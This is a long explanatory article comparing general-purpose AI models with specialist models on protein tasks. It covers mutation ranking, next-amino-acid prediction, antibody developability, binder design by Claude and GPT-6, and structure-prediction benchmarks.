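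Solvent's starting model had already been trained on a lot of retrosynthesis data but solved only 0.2% of the targets. Training on a stronger model's worked examples raised this to 6%, and a first round of reinforcement learning raised it to 23%. The researchers then retrained the model on the best of its own solutions, which brought it to 29%, and a final round of reinforcement learning took it to 62%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on the task, which a developer could also give to a domain-restricted model. But Solvent could begin that practice only because it was already a language model and had a stronger one to learn from.

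Its result is good evidence that a developer can confine a small model's use to one task with little loss of capability, but much weaker evidence that someone could have built the model from chemistry data alone. The comparison is also slightly out of date because it omits GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released the month before.

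## Proteins: predicting sequences and ranking mutations

Chemists are short of good training data, but protein scientists have billions of amino-acid sequences, many free to download. Until recently, specialist models trained on those sequences were the obvious tools for protein work. A general-purpose model has now overtaken the open specialist models at predicting the next amino acid in a protein. General-purpose models still trail the best specialist models at ranking mutations, which is more useful.

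### Proteins as text

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long. Living things use 20 main kinds, and biologists give each kind a letter, so they can write a protein as a string of text. One of the two chains of human insulin, for example, begins FVNQHLCGSH. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does.

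In 1965 Margaret Dayhoff published an atlas of all 65 protein sequences then known. Microsoft recently named a collection after the atlas, and says the collection includes the largest open dataset of natural proteins. Губайловский, in *Языковые нейросети бросают вызов специализированным моделям в белковой биологии*, says that ESM3, a well-known specialist model, was trained on 3.15 billion sequences. Nobody has experimented on the great majority of these proteins, because reading a sequence from DNA is far cheaper than finding out what the protein does.

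### How a protein language model learns

A protein language model learns from these strings much as a general-purpose model learns from ordinary text. Some, such as ProGen3, predict each amino acid from the ones before it. Others, such as ESM-2, predict hidden amino acids from those on both sides. In both cases, training raises the probability the model gives to the correct amino acid.

Protein sequences contain information about biology because evolution has filtered them. An organism with a broken version of an essential protein leaves no descendants, so the variations that survive in a protein family are mostly ones the protein can tolerate. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein and attract each other because their charges are opposite. Some related proteins will have the charges swapped, but few will have two positive charges. A model that predicts both positions well has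 learned something about the protein's shape without being trained on structures.

To judge a mutation, a researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the new amino acid and the original. Suppose position 40 of a protein is leucine, and the model gives leucine a probability of 0.5, isoleucine 0.2 and aspartate 0.001. Changing leucine to isoleucine scores log(0.2/0.5) = −0.9, and changing it to aspartate scores log(0.001/0.5) = −6.2. The model therefore predicts that the second change is much more damaging. That makes sense if position 40 is buried inside the protein, because leucine and isoleucine are both oily while aspartate carries a charge.

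This method assumes that the more probable sequence works better. *From Likelihood to Fitness* points out that the assumption often fails, especially in larger models, because probability also reflects how species are related and which of them biologists chose to sequence. If a database contains thousands of nearly identical proteins from one popular laboratory bacterium, a model trained on it will assign high probability to their sequences whether or not those sequences work better than the alternatives.

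### Why researchers rank mutations

Geneticists use these scores to find genes that affect a trait. A standard method, the burden test, counts the rare variants each person carries in a gene and checks whether the count correlates with the trait. Jang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a protein language model's predictions to estimate the size of each variant's effect, and found about 46% more associations than standard burden tests.

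Protein engineers use the scores to decide which mutants to make. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single mutants (19 alternatives at each position) and about 16 million double mutants. A laboratory can make only a small fraction of them, so a model that ranks the good ones near the top saves a lot of work, even if it can't predict exactly how good each one will be.

Researchers test such a model against deep mutational scans, in which a laboratory makes many mutants of one protein and measures how well each binds, withstands heat or performs some other function. ProteinGym, the standard collection, contains 217 of these scans, covering about 2.4 million mutants, according to *ProtLingo* (2026). Models usually make their predictions without training on any of the measurements.

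The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of mutants and *d* is the difference between a mutant's two ranks. Here is an example with five mutants:

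| Mutant | Measured rank | Predicted rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. The model misplaced only A and put the other four mutants in the right order. But A was the best mutant, and an engineer who made only the model's top three would have missed it.

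### PG-LLM

In *PG-LLM*, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave this test to 13 general-purpose models and compared them with 95 published predictors. Each model ranked 50 mutants from each of the 217 assays. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) reports that the prompt contained the original sequence, a description of the assay and the list of mutants. The general-purpose models had no tools.

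Claude Opus 5 reached an average rank correlation of 0.406 and beat 49 of the 95 predictors. The widely used ESM2-650M, a version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, reached 0.411, and the leading specialist, VenusREM, reached 0.523. If measurements and predictions both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.406 means putting about 64% of pairs of mutants in the right order, and 0.523 means about 68%. Random guessing would get 50%, so Claude is well above chance, but even VenusREM would get about a third of pairs wrong.

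The leading specialist models use information that Claude didn't have. VenusREM uses the protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure, and an alignment, which lines up related proteins letter by letter. The alignment shows which amino acids evolution has allowed at each position, and the structure shows which ones touch each other. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) introduces PoET-2, another predictor that can use both, and finds that structure helps mainly in predicting stability, with little or no benefit in judging variants found in patients. PoET-2 has only 182 million parameters, so a model doesn't have to be large to use this information. A general-purpose model with tools could look up the same information, but Arora and colleagues tested the models without tools.

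Specialist models are also still improving. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) describes an add-on that raised ESM3's rank correlation on ProteinGym from 0.442 to 0.483 and improved the other models it was tried on. These figures are only roughly comparable with those from PG-LLM, which used samples of 50 mutants.

Memorisation could have helped the general-purpose models, since the ProteinGym measurements are public and many appear in papers. PG-LLM now also includes 59 tasks from recently published studies, which makes it a better test.

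Newer general-purpose models seem to be better at ranking mutations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) is mostly about designing proteins, but the company also tested how well its models rank mutations by their effect on stability. GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 and the older GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). No specialist system's score is given for comparison, and OpenAI warned that memorisation may have affected some of its benchmarks.

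### Tu's next-amino-acid test

A general-purpose model might rank mutations well because its developer trained it on protein databases, or because it has read a great deal about proteins. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, set out to tell these explanations apart. Xinming Tu works at Phylo, a company in California, and published the results in November with Leo Tianlai Chen of Harvard Medical School. They couldn't use famous proteins. Most leading models can recite the sequence of green fluorescent protein, for example, because it appears in countless papers. The test worked as follows:

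1. Tu chose 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms). They came from 167 families of unknown function in Pfam, a database that groups related proteins. No family had a solved structure or more than three papers about it. No protein had a relative in UniProt, the main public sequence database, that shared 90% or more of its amino acids.
2. He cut each protein at five points and gave each model everything before the cut. The model wrote the next ten amino acids, and he scored the first.
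3. He repeated the test with the amino acids of each protein shuffled into a random order.

Some amino acids are much more common than others, so a model can do slightly better than chance just by guessing a common one. This works equally well on shuffled proteins, so the gap between a model's accuracy on real and shuffled proteins measures how much its accuracy depends on the order of the amino acids. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. The table shows the gap for a selection of models.

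| Model | Type | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | general-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | protein language model | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | protein language model | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general-purpose | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | general-purpose | 14.9 |
| ProtGPT3-1.3B | protein language model | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | general-purpose | 9.6 |
| ESM-2 650M | protein language model | 7.0 |
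| GPT-6 Astra | general-purpose | 2.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | general-purpose | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | general-purpose | 0.9 |

Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model that Tu ran. The 14 models from other developers all scored between 0 and 3 points. Some of them were also given the raw sequence to continue, without a question, and did no better, so the chat format wasn't the reason for their low scores.

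The test somewhat disadvantages ESM-2, which normally uses the amino acids on both sides of the missing one. When Tu gave it both sides, its gap rose to 34.6 points, still well below that of Fable 5.2, which was given only one side.

### Did Claude learn from sequence databases?

Tu's main evidence that the recent Claude models learned from a protein database is that they did better on larger families, as the protein language models did. He tested this by adding 90 smaller families, with as few as 20 proteins each, to make 257 in all. One would expect this trend from training on a database, where the patterns of a large family appear thousands of times and those of a small one only a few dozen times. Training on papers wouldn't produce it, since hardly any papers discuss these families, and the latest Claude models succeed even on families with no papers at all. GPT and Gemini models stayed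 near zero even on the large families, which suggests that large families aren't simply easier for any model.

This evidence doesn't show whether developers added a sequence database to the training data on purpose or collected sequence files from the web by accident. But Claude's gap rose from 0.9 points in Opus 4.6 to 8.9 in Opus 4.7, which looks more like a deliberate change.

A model trained on a database might also have just memorised it. To check this, Tu and Chen collected 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. None had an earlier known relative that shared half or more of its amino acids. The latest Claude models could still predict them, so the models must have learned patterns that carry over from more distant relatives, as protein language models do. The set is small, but the result makes pure memorisation very unlikely.

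Mungall and Joachimiak, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, repeated part of the test on 68 of the families. Fable 5.2 again did better on real proteins than on shuffled ones, by 17.6 points at its low reasoning setting and 29.4 at its high one. Opus 5.5 had a clear gap only at the high setting, where it was 11.8 points. But both models did much worse than they had in Tu's test. On the same questions, Fable 5.2's accuracy on real proteins was 58.8% in his test and 25.0% or 41.2% in theirs, depending on the setting.

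They suspect that their software was partly responsible, because it added so much text that a one-sentence prompt came to 5,851 tokens. They also let the models sample answers at random instead of always giving the most likely one. Neither explanation has been checked. The repeat supports Tu's finding that Claude can do this, but the evidence for the size of its lead over ProGen3 comes only from his set-up, since a gap of 29.4 points would be slightly below ProGen3's 32.5.

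### Judging mutations without predicting sequences

Mungall and Joachimiak also tested whether the models could tell when a single mutation would stop an enzyme from working. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and most need a particular aspartate to do this. Mungall and Joachimiak took 20 active kinases and changed that aspartate to asparagine, a very similar amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon called all 20 originals active and none of the mutants active.

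To check whether the models were rejecting any protein that looked altered, Mungall and Joachimiak made the same types of change at unimportant positions in kinases and other enzymes. The two Claude models classified all 58 of these control proteins as active. When the change was at a position the enzyme needs, Fable 5.2 classified only three of 58 as active and Opus 5.5 classified eight. The test shows that the models respond to the right position. Their classifications are probably correct, but nobody measured the activity of any of these mutants.

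Gemini 4 Neon had no detectable gap on the next-amino-acid test, although it was tested only at its low reasoning setting. It could evidently judge the kinase mutants without being noticeably good at predicting sequences. Biologists have written a lot about which amino acids kinases need, and a model trained on enough of this literature can check whether a mutant has them. GPT-6 Astra shows a similar pattern. Tu mentions that Atharv Jayprakash found GPT-6 Astra could rank variants of SOD1, a much-studied human protein, as well as ESM-2 could. Its gap on the little-studied proteins, however, was only 2.9 points. General-purpose models therefore seem to have two ways to judge a mutation, from the literature and from sequences, and Claude may use both.

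Models can also make errors by relying on knowledge from the literature. Mungall and Joachimiak tested the three models on 20 proteins that Swiss-Prot, the curated part of UniProt, names as inactive kinases. Each model called 18 or 19 of them inactive, but the name it gave for the protein nearly always already contained "inactive" or "pseudokinase". At least two of the 20 had shown kinase activity in a published experiment, yet all three models called those two inactive.

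In another case, the models seem to have correctly identified a position that the UniProt database has wrong. UniProt lists the most important amino acid of an enzyme called YrfG at position 9, but all three models put it at position 16. Mungall and Joachimiak aligned YrfG with seven related proteins whose key position had experimental support, and in all seven that position matched position 16 of YrfG.

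### A general-purpose model with the specialist's data

Fable 5.2 overtook the protein language models at predicting sequences by learning from the same kind of data as they did. Its other training, in areas such as code and law, doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT and Gemini models are about as broad as Claude and score near zero.

A developer could therefore give a protein-only model the ingredient that mattered. Whether it would then match Fable 5.2 probably depends on its size. ProtGPT3's gap grew from 11.6 to 27.7 points when its parameters increased from 1.3 billion to 10 billion, and the gap might well keep growing in larger models. Anthropic hasn't published Fable 5.2's size, but the model is almost certainly much larger than any open protein language model. Few organisations could justify the budget to train a model that large for a single field, while a company that sells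 a general-purpose model can spread the cost over all the model's uses.

The practical value of Fable 5.2's lead is also uncertain, because biologists rarely need to predict the next amino acid of a protein. They want to know what a protein does or how to improve it, and skill at predicting amino acids doesn't guarantee skill at either. ESM-2 had a gap of only 7.0 points when it saw one side of the cut, yet it ranks mutations slightly better than Claude Opus 5. The specialist system VenusREM is still well ahead on the published scores for ranking mutations, so a laboratory that uses only specialist systems loses nothing on that task by this measure.

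### Antibody developability

Many modern drugs are antibodies, proteins that bind to a chosen target in the body. An antibody that binds well can still fail as a drug because it forms clumps, falls apart when warm or sticks to the wrong molecules. An antibody's developability is how free it is of such problems.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, using no specialist tools, scored 37.98 on a developability test that combines six sets of antibody measurements, the highest of any model tested, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6登顶第一，AlphaFold之后最大震撼，成抗体预测最强AI* (2026). The test is part of the DDD Benchmark, run by Insilico Medicine, the company behind the C3LM chemistry models. Insilico says it uses its own unpublished test sets and public data from which it has removed material the models might have seen, so memorisation should be less of a problem.

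The report gives no specialist model's score on the same test, though it presents this as a general-purpose model taking over work from specialist ones. Rim Shayakhmetov, one of the researchers it quotes, asked what specialised models normally score. Insilico offers the benchmark for any model with a standard chat interface, which most specialist antibody predictors lack, and this may be why the comparison is missing.

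The closest evidence on specialists comes from a competition held in late 2025 by Ginkgo Datapoints, a company that produces biological data. *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* reports that 113 teams predicted five properties of antibodies, including how stable they are when heated and how readily they stick to one another. Teams could train on 246 antibodies, and the organisers scored them on 80 others whose results were secret. Different entries won on different properties, and the report's subtitle includes the phrase "limited model performance".

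This was a different test, so its results can't be compared with Astra's 37.98, but it suggests that the specialists Astra would have to beat are fairly weak. They had 246 antibodies to learn from, while ESM3 had 3.15 billion sequences. When measurements are this scarce, a specialist's training data give it much less of an advantage, and a general-purpose model's knowledge of chemistry and the published literature may matter more.

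## Proteins: predicting structures and designing binders

A protein's sequence is a string of letters, which suits a language model, but its structure is a set of positions in space. Specialist systems have dominated work on structures since AlphaFold 2 won the field's main contest in 2020, and general-purpose models are still far behind at predicting a structure from a sequence alone. General-purpose models have made more progress in designing new proteins, first by running the specialist systems and then, in November 2026, by working out protein shapes themselves.

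### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Given a new sequence, AlphaFold works roughly as follows:

1. It searches databases for related proteins and aligns their sequences. It may also look up the measured structure of a relative, which biologists call a template.
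2. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. If positions 12 and 80 tend to change together across the family, they probably touch in the folded protein, and their entry reflects that.
3. It adjusts the entries to fit one another. If 12 is close to 80 and 80 is close to 140, for example, 12 can't be far from 140.
4. It turns the table into coordinates. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them in small steps towards a plausible structure.
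5. It estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is.

*bish-bash-fold* argues that relying on clues from related proteins limits these predictors on proteins designed from scratch, which have no evolutionary relatives. ESMFold2, which the research organisation Biohub released in 2026, gets much of the same information from a protein language model, and its faster version needs no alignment. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that ESMFold2 has already produced an open atlas that greatly enlarges the known range of proteins.

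AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2 can also predict how two proteins fit together. Designers call this co-folding and use it to check their designs.

### How specialists design a binder

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as antibody drugs do. One that sticks to an inflammatory signal, for instance, can stop the signal from reaching its receptor. Designers usually make a new binder in four stages, with a different specialist system for each of the first three:

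1. RFdiffusion proposes a shape. Its developers at the University of Washington added random noise to known structures and trained a network to remove it. To design a binder, the network starts from pure noise next to the target and removes a little at a time until a plausible protein backbone remains. The backbone is the chain without the side groups that distinguish one amino acid from another.
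2. ProteinMPNN, from the same laboratory, chooses the amino acids. It looks at the backbone around each position and at the amino acids it has already placed nearby, and gives a probability to each of the 20 kinds. A position buried in the core, for example, will probably get an oily one. This task is known as inverse folding, because it goes from structure to sequence.
3. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold or ESMFold2 co-folds each sequence with the target. Designers discard a sequence if the prediction doesn't match the intended shape or if the predictor has little confidence in it.
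4. A laboratory makes the surviving designs and measures whether they bind. The share that do is the hit rate.

An expert needs days or weeks to choose which part of the target to bind, install the programs, decide how strict to be and notice when something has gone wrong.

### Claude's campaign of August 2026

Anthropic tested whether Claude could do the expert's part in designing protein binders. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a campaign in which Claude Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview received the names of their targets, a budget for renting AI chips and a prompt of about 16,000 words. They had to deliver 30 ranked designs for each target, and nobody helped them with any design decision.

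About a third of the prompt was scientific guidance. It named the tools for each stage and required Claude to generate at least 50 backbones per target with each of seven methods. The rest covered how to run a long project, including pacing the budget, supervising sub-agents and verifying results before reporting them. Anthropic had refined that part over several test campaigns.

The prompt also told Claude to rank its designs by a score based on three structure predictors combined: ESMFold2, its fast version and Protenix v2. Shanehsazzadeh had compared several predictors on 3,532 designs from earlier projects, of which 391 were known to bind. He measured them by average precision, which is higher when binders are nearer the top of the ranking. For example, suppose a score ranks five designs and only the first and fourth bind. The share of binders is 1/1 down to the first binder and 2/4 down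 to the second, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gets 1. AlphaFold 3 got 0.55, ESMFold2 got 0.61, its fast version got 0.62, and the combination of three got 0.66.

Claude chose the binding sites itself. For ten targets, biologists already knew where a natural partner attaches, and for eight of them Claude aimed at least 91% of its designs at the same site. It then ran ten shape generators, including RFdiffusion and its successor RFdiffusion3, and used a variant of ProteinMPNN for most of the sequences. Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs without seeing each other's results.

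| | Time | Designs | Bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 48 hours | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 24 hours each | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |

Opus 4.8 also worked on two targets separately, producing 90 designs, four of which bound. In all, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and Claude had at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets. Two of the 14 were marginal, with only one of 30 designs binding to the enzyme 15-PGDH and three of 90 to BBF-14, itself an artificial protein. No designs bound to maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold. A sixteenth target clumped together during the tests and gave no usable results.

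Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but it also had 2.8 times the computing budget per target, so either change may explain the improvement. Mythos Preview, the more capable model, didn't always do better than Opus 4.8. Only Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, the inflammatory signal that the drug Humira blocks, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares these rates with the 10 to 15% typical today, a figure it derived from a public collection of design results. Competitions that Adaptyv had run on six of the same targets provide a closer comparison. Claude's designs bound more often than the entrants' on four of the six. On RBX1, which helps cells destroy unwanted proteins, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries.

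Claude had some advantages in this comparison, because the entrants included non-experts and Claude's reading list contained the results of four of the six competitions. But it didn't simply copy known proteins. For 98% of its designs, a search of the Protein Data Bank found no protein with even 30% of the same amino acids.

### How much of the success belongs to the specialists?

Anthropic says plainly that Claude used publicly available specialist models, but many headlines gave Claude all the credit. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, objects that Claude coordinated tools that designers use every day and hadn't learned any new protein physics. It also followed a prompt that perhaps only a couple of thousand people could have written. He thinks a good laboratory could have got similar results a couple of years earlier, but he is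 impressed that someone without years of training can now run such a campaign.

In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, the computational biologist Claus Wilke (2026) attributes Claude's ability to beat human protein engineers who had the same tools to ESMFold2, which was so new that few designers were using it to score binders. His source is a video by Brandon Frenz, a biochemist with more than a decade of experience in protein design, who points out that the prompt specified ESMFold2. Frenz also estimates that Claude used about 100 times as much computation as it needed, and that a designer could spend less than $200 on the right tools and get binders of similar quality to those that cost $20,000 with Claude.

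Several of Anthropic's own results support this argument. Claude's ranking of its designs had an average precision of 0.48, while the co-folding score it was largely based on reached 0.52 when Shanehsazzadeh recomputed it afterwards, so Claude's judgement added nothing measurable to the specialists' score. The choice of shape generator doesn't seem to have mattered a great deal either. All seven of the main generators produced binders, at hit rates between 22% and 43%, as one would expect if good scoring accounted for much of the success.

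But Anthropic didn't run a campaign without ESMFold2, so nobody knows how much of the improvement is due to it. Shanehsazzadeh also rescored the finished designs with seven predictors that Claude's ranking score hadn't used, and together they reached 0.57. This comparison is unfair to ESMFold2, because Claude had already thrown out the designs that ESMFold2 scored badly, but it suggests that other predictors provide useful information too.

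Wilke wonders whether whoever wrote the prompt just got lucky, since the licence for AlphaFold 3 ruled out using it. The licence did rule it out, but the comparison on 3,532 designs, which Anthropic had used Claude to run, also gave the company good evidence for its choice. Wilke allows that Claude may have contributed something if the campaign persuades other designers to switch to ESMFold2.

This result relied on specialist systems, and if Frenz is right, a human expert using the same systems would do about as well for far less money, though the $200 covers only computation, not the expert's time. Without a general-purpose model, a laboratory that employs such an expert would lose some speed but probably little quality, while a laboratory that has no such expert would lose much more. Anthropic advises combining human experts with Claude, and expects expert designers who guide Claude to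 get better results than Claude got alone.

Anthropic already restricts one of its general-purpose models by field, though it blocks a field rather than limiting the model to one. In August, it was blocking protein design for ordinary users of Claude Fable 5 because the same skills could help someone develop a biological weapon. It was also preparing to give approved scientists access.

### Shapes from reasoning and code

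OpenAI made a bolder claim in a November preprint, *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology: Beyond Specialized Models*. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes of its binders by reasoning and writing ordinary programs, whereas Claude had relied on RFdiffusion and similar systems for the geometry.

This is less strange than it sounds, because much of a protein's geometry is regular. The commonest element is the alpha helix, a coil in which each amino acid turns 100° around the axis and rises 1.5 ångströms along it (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The central carbon atom of amino acid number *i* therefore sits at about

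(2.3 cos 100*i*°, 2.3 sin 100*i*°, 1.5*i*)

with distances in ångströms. A few lines of code can lay three such helices side by side and connect them, which is already a common design for a small binder. The difficult part is placing them so that the right surface meets the target. For the immune receptor IL-7Rα, GPT-6.2 first proposed ways in which the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would support them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

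OpenAI had a protein company, Onava, test 322 binders designed this way, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that the five targets were all human proteins: PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A. Of the 35 successful binders, 18 were for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA (oaoage).

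In this experiment, GPT-6.2 drew the protein shapes, a specialist model then supplied the amino acid sequences, and specialist tools picked the candidates to test. However, らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models don't call specialised biology models "to generate those designs".

| | Claude, August | GPT-6.2, November |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | RFdiffusion3, PXDesign and other specialists | GPT-6.2's reasoning and code |
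| Sequence | mostly a variant of ProteinMPNN | a specialist model |
| Screening | ESMFold2 and Protenix v2 | specialist structure predictors |
| Targets | 15 | 5 |
| Designs tested | 1,320 | 322 |
| Designs that bound | 354 (26.8%) | 35 (10.9%) |

The second experiment tested GPT-6 on choosing amino acids for a given structure, the step it had skipped in the first. OpenAI started with six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and had the model rewrite the three loops that touch the target. Of 182 new versions, 128 (70%) bound. The model also redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound their targets.

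These rates are much higher because the task is easier. The original antibody already binds, its framework stays in place, and a new loop may keep some of the amino acids that matter most. A useful comparison would be to give the same antibodies to ProteinMPNN and count how many of its versions bind. Together, the two experiments cover both halves of protein design, but neither had GPT-6 do the whole job of inventing a shape, writing its sequence and choosing the final designs.

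### Benchmarks for protein design

OpenAI also tested its models on 14 kinds of computational protein task. One was MotifBench, in which the designer is given a fragment of structure and must produce a whole protein that holds it in exactly the right position. An engineer might do this to move the few amino acids that carry out an enzyme's reaction into a smaller or sturdier protein. An internal OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, the model used in the laboratory tests of new binders, scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

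The internal model's lead is the best evidence in the preprint that a general-purpose model can beat a specialist at designing shapes, but it has two weaknesses. First, no laboratory has made these proteins. MotifBench's standard procedure relies on specialist programs, using ProteinMPNN to write sequences for each shape and ESMFold to check whether they would fold into it, and a shape that passes both steps may still fail in the laboratory. Second, RFdiffusion is several years old, and Claude's campaign used its successor for more than twice as many designs.

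When asked to design proteins with a specified overall fold, OpenAI's model scored 18.9%, barely above the 17.1% of the specialist Proteina. The gap was much wider in docking, or predicting how a small molecule sits on a protein, where GPT-6.2 scored 93% and the specialist DiffDock-L scored 50%. OpenAI's warning about memorisation may well apply to docking, because docking test sets usually come from published structures.

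The models can design proteins, but they did badly at AlphaFold's task of predicting a whole structure from its sequence. A model designing a protein can stick to neat bundles of helices, which are easy to describe in code, but to predict a natural protein's structure it has to work out whatever shape evolution produced.

### Why the hit rates are hard to compare

OpenAI's 10.9% is lower than the 19% in the original RFdiffusion study and much lower than Claude's 26.8%. All three figures depend on more than the quality of the model.

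The hit rate depends most on the choice of targets. On Claude's three easiest targets (TREM2, VEGF-A and IL-7Rα), 175 of 270 designs (65%) bound. On the three hardest, four of 210 (2%) did. Anthropic could have reported either figure as its hit rate with different targets. Adaptyv says the targets came from its past competitions and benchmarks, so they were at least not chosen to suit Claude.

Four of OpenAI's five targets were also among Claude's, so the results can be roughly compared. If OpenAI divided its 322 designs evenly, it tested about 64 on each target, and its hit rates were about 12% on VEGF-A and 5% on IL-7Rα, compared with 60% and 54% for Claude. More than half of GPT-6.2's binders came from IL-17A, the one target Claude didn't attempt. On this evidence, the specialists' shapes were considerably better than GPT-6.2's, though Claude also had a scoring method that Anthropic had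 tuned for the task.

The definition of a binder matters too. Chemists describe the strength of binding by the dissociation constant, *K*, which is the concentration of target at which half the binder molecules are occupied. At concentration *c*, the occupied share is

*c* / (*c* + *K*)

so a lower *K* means tighter binding. Take a weak design with a *K* of 10 micromolar. At 1 micromolar, the highest concentration in the tests of Claude's designs, only 9% of its molecules would be occupied, and the laboratory might well see nothing. At 10 micromolar half would be, and the same design would count as a hit. Even with nearly the same range of concentrations, Adaptyv and Twist disagreed about 11% of the designs they both measured.

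A hit rate also does not measure how tightly the hits bind. Of Claude's 354 binders, 90 had a *K* below 10 nanomolar, which Anthropic counts as high affinity. The best RBX1 design was among them, at 3.9 nanomolar, and bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winner.

The success rate also depends on how far down the ranked list a team tests. Across Claude's three main campaigns, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, but only 28% of all 30 did. A team that orders five designs per target will report a better rate than one that orders 50, even if their methods are identical. Good screening also raises the rate. GPT-6.2's designs presumably went through better screening than those in the original RFdiffusion study, so its shapes may be further behind RFdiffusion's than the gap between 10.9% and 19% indicates.

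Specialist systems have also improved since that study. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports hit rates of up to 63.5% in a campaign with 133 targets and more than a million candidates. *Latent-X* (2025) reports hit rates above 90% for macrocyclic peptides (small rings of amino acids) on every target tested, with only 30 to 100 designs tested per target. These results show that 19% is an old standard, but they aren't directly comparable with GPT-6.2's average because they are the best results of strong systems and macrocyclic peptides are a different kind of binder.

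A fair test would run shapes from GPT-6.2 and a current specialist model for the same targets through the same sequence designer and screening program, then send equal numbers of designs from each to one laboratory. Without such a test, the laboratory results show that a general-purpose model can design shapes that work, but not that anyone should prefer them to a specialist's.

### Folding proteins without a specialist

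Structure prediction allows a cleaner comparison, because predictions can be checked against measured structures. The field's main contest, CASP, has taken place every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and entrants predict those structures from the proteins' amino-acid sequences.

The usual score is GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages:

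GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A prediction with 25% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 45% within 2, 70% within 4 and 88% within 8 would score 57. It gets the overall fold mostly right but is too rough for designing a drug. A prediction with 3%, 8%, 25% and 60% at the same distances would score 24, and a biologist would learn little from it.

In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the targets of the 2024 contest, CASP16. They could write and run programs within a fixed time but could not use other neural networks, such as AlphaFold and ESMFold2. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 when it couldn't.

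The databases help so much because they contain templates, which are known structures of proteins related to the target. An agent can copy a template's backbone, swap in the target's amino acids and rebuild the parts that differ. Biologists worked this way for decades before AlphaFold. The agents scored close to AlphaFold 3 on targets with a close template. Where a search found no template, their average score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's.

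Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents at protein folding. A language model can write a usable structure-prediction program in one session, which is surprising. But the agents were competitive only where they could copy much of the answer, and AlphaFold is most valuable where that isn't possible.

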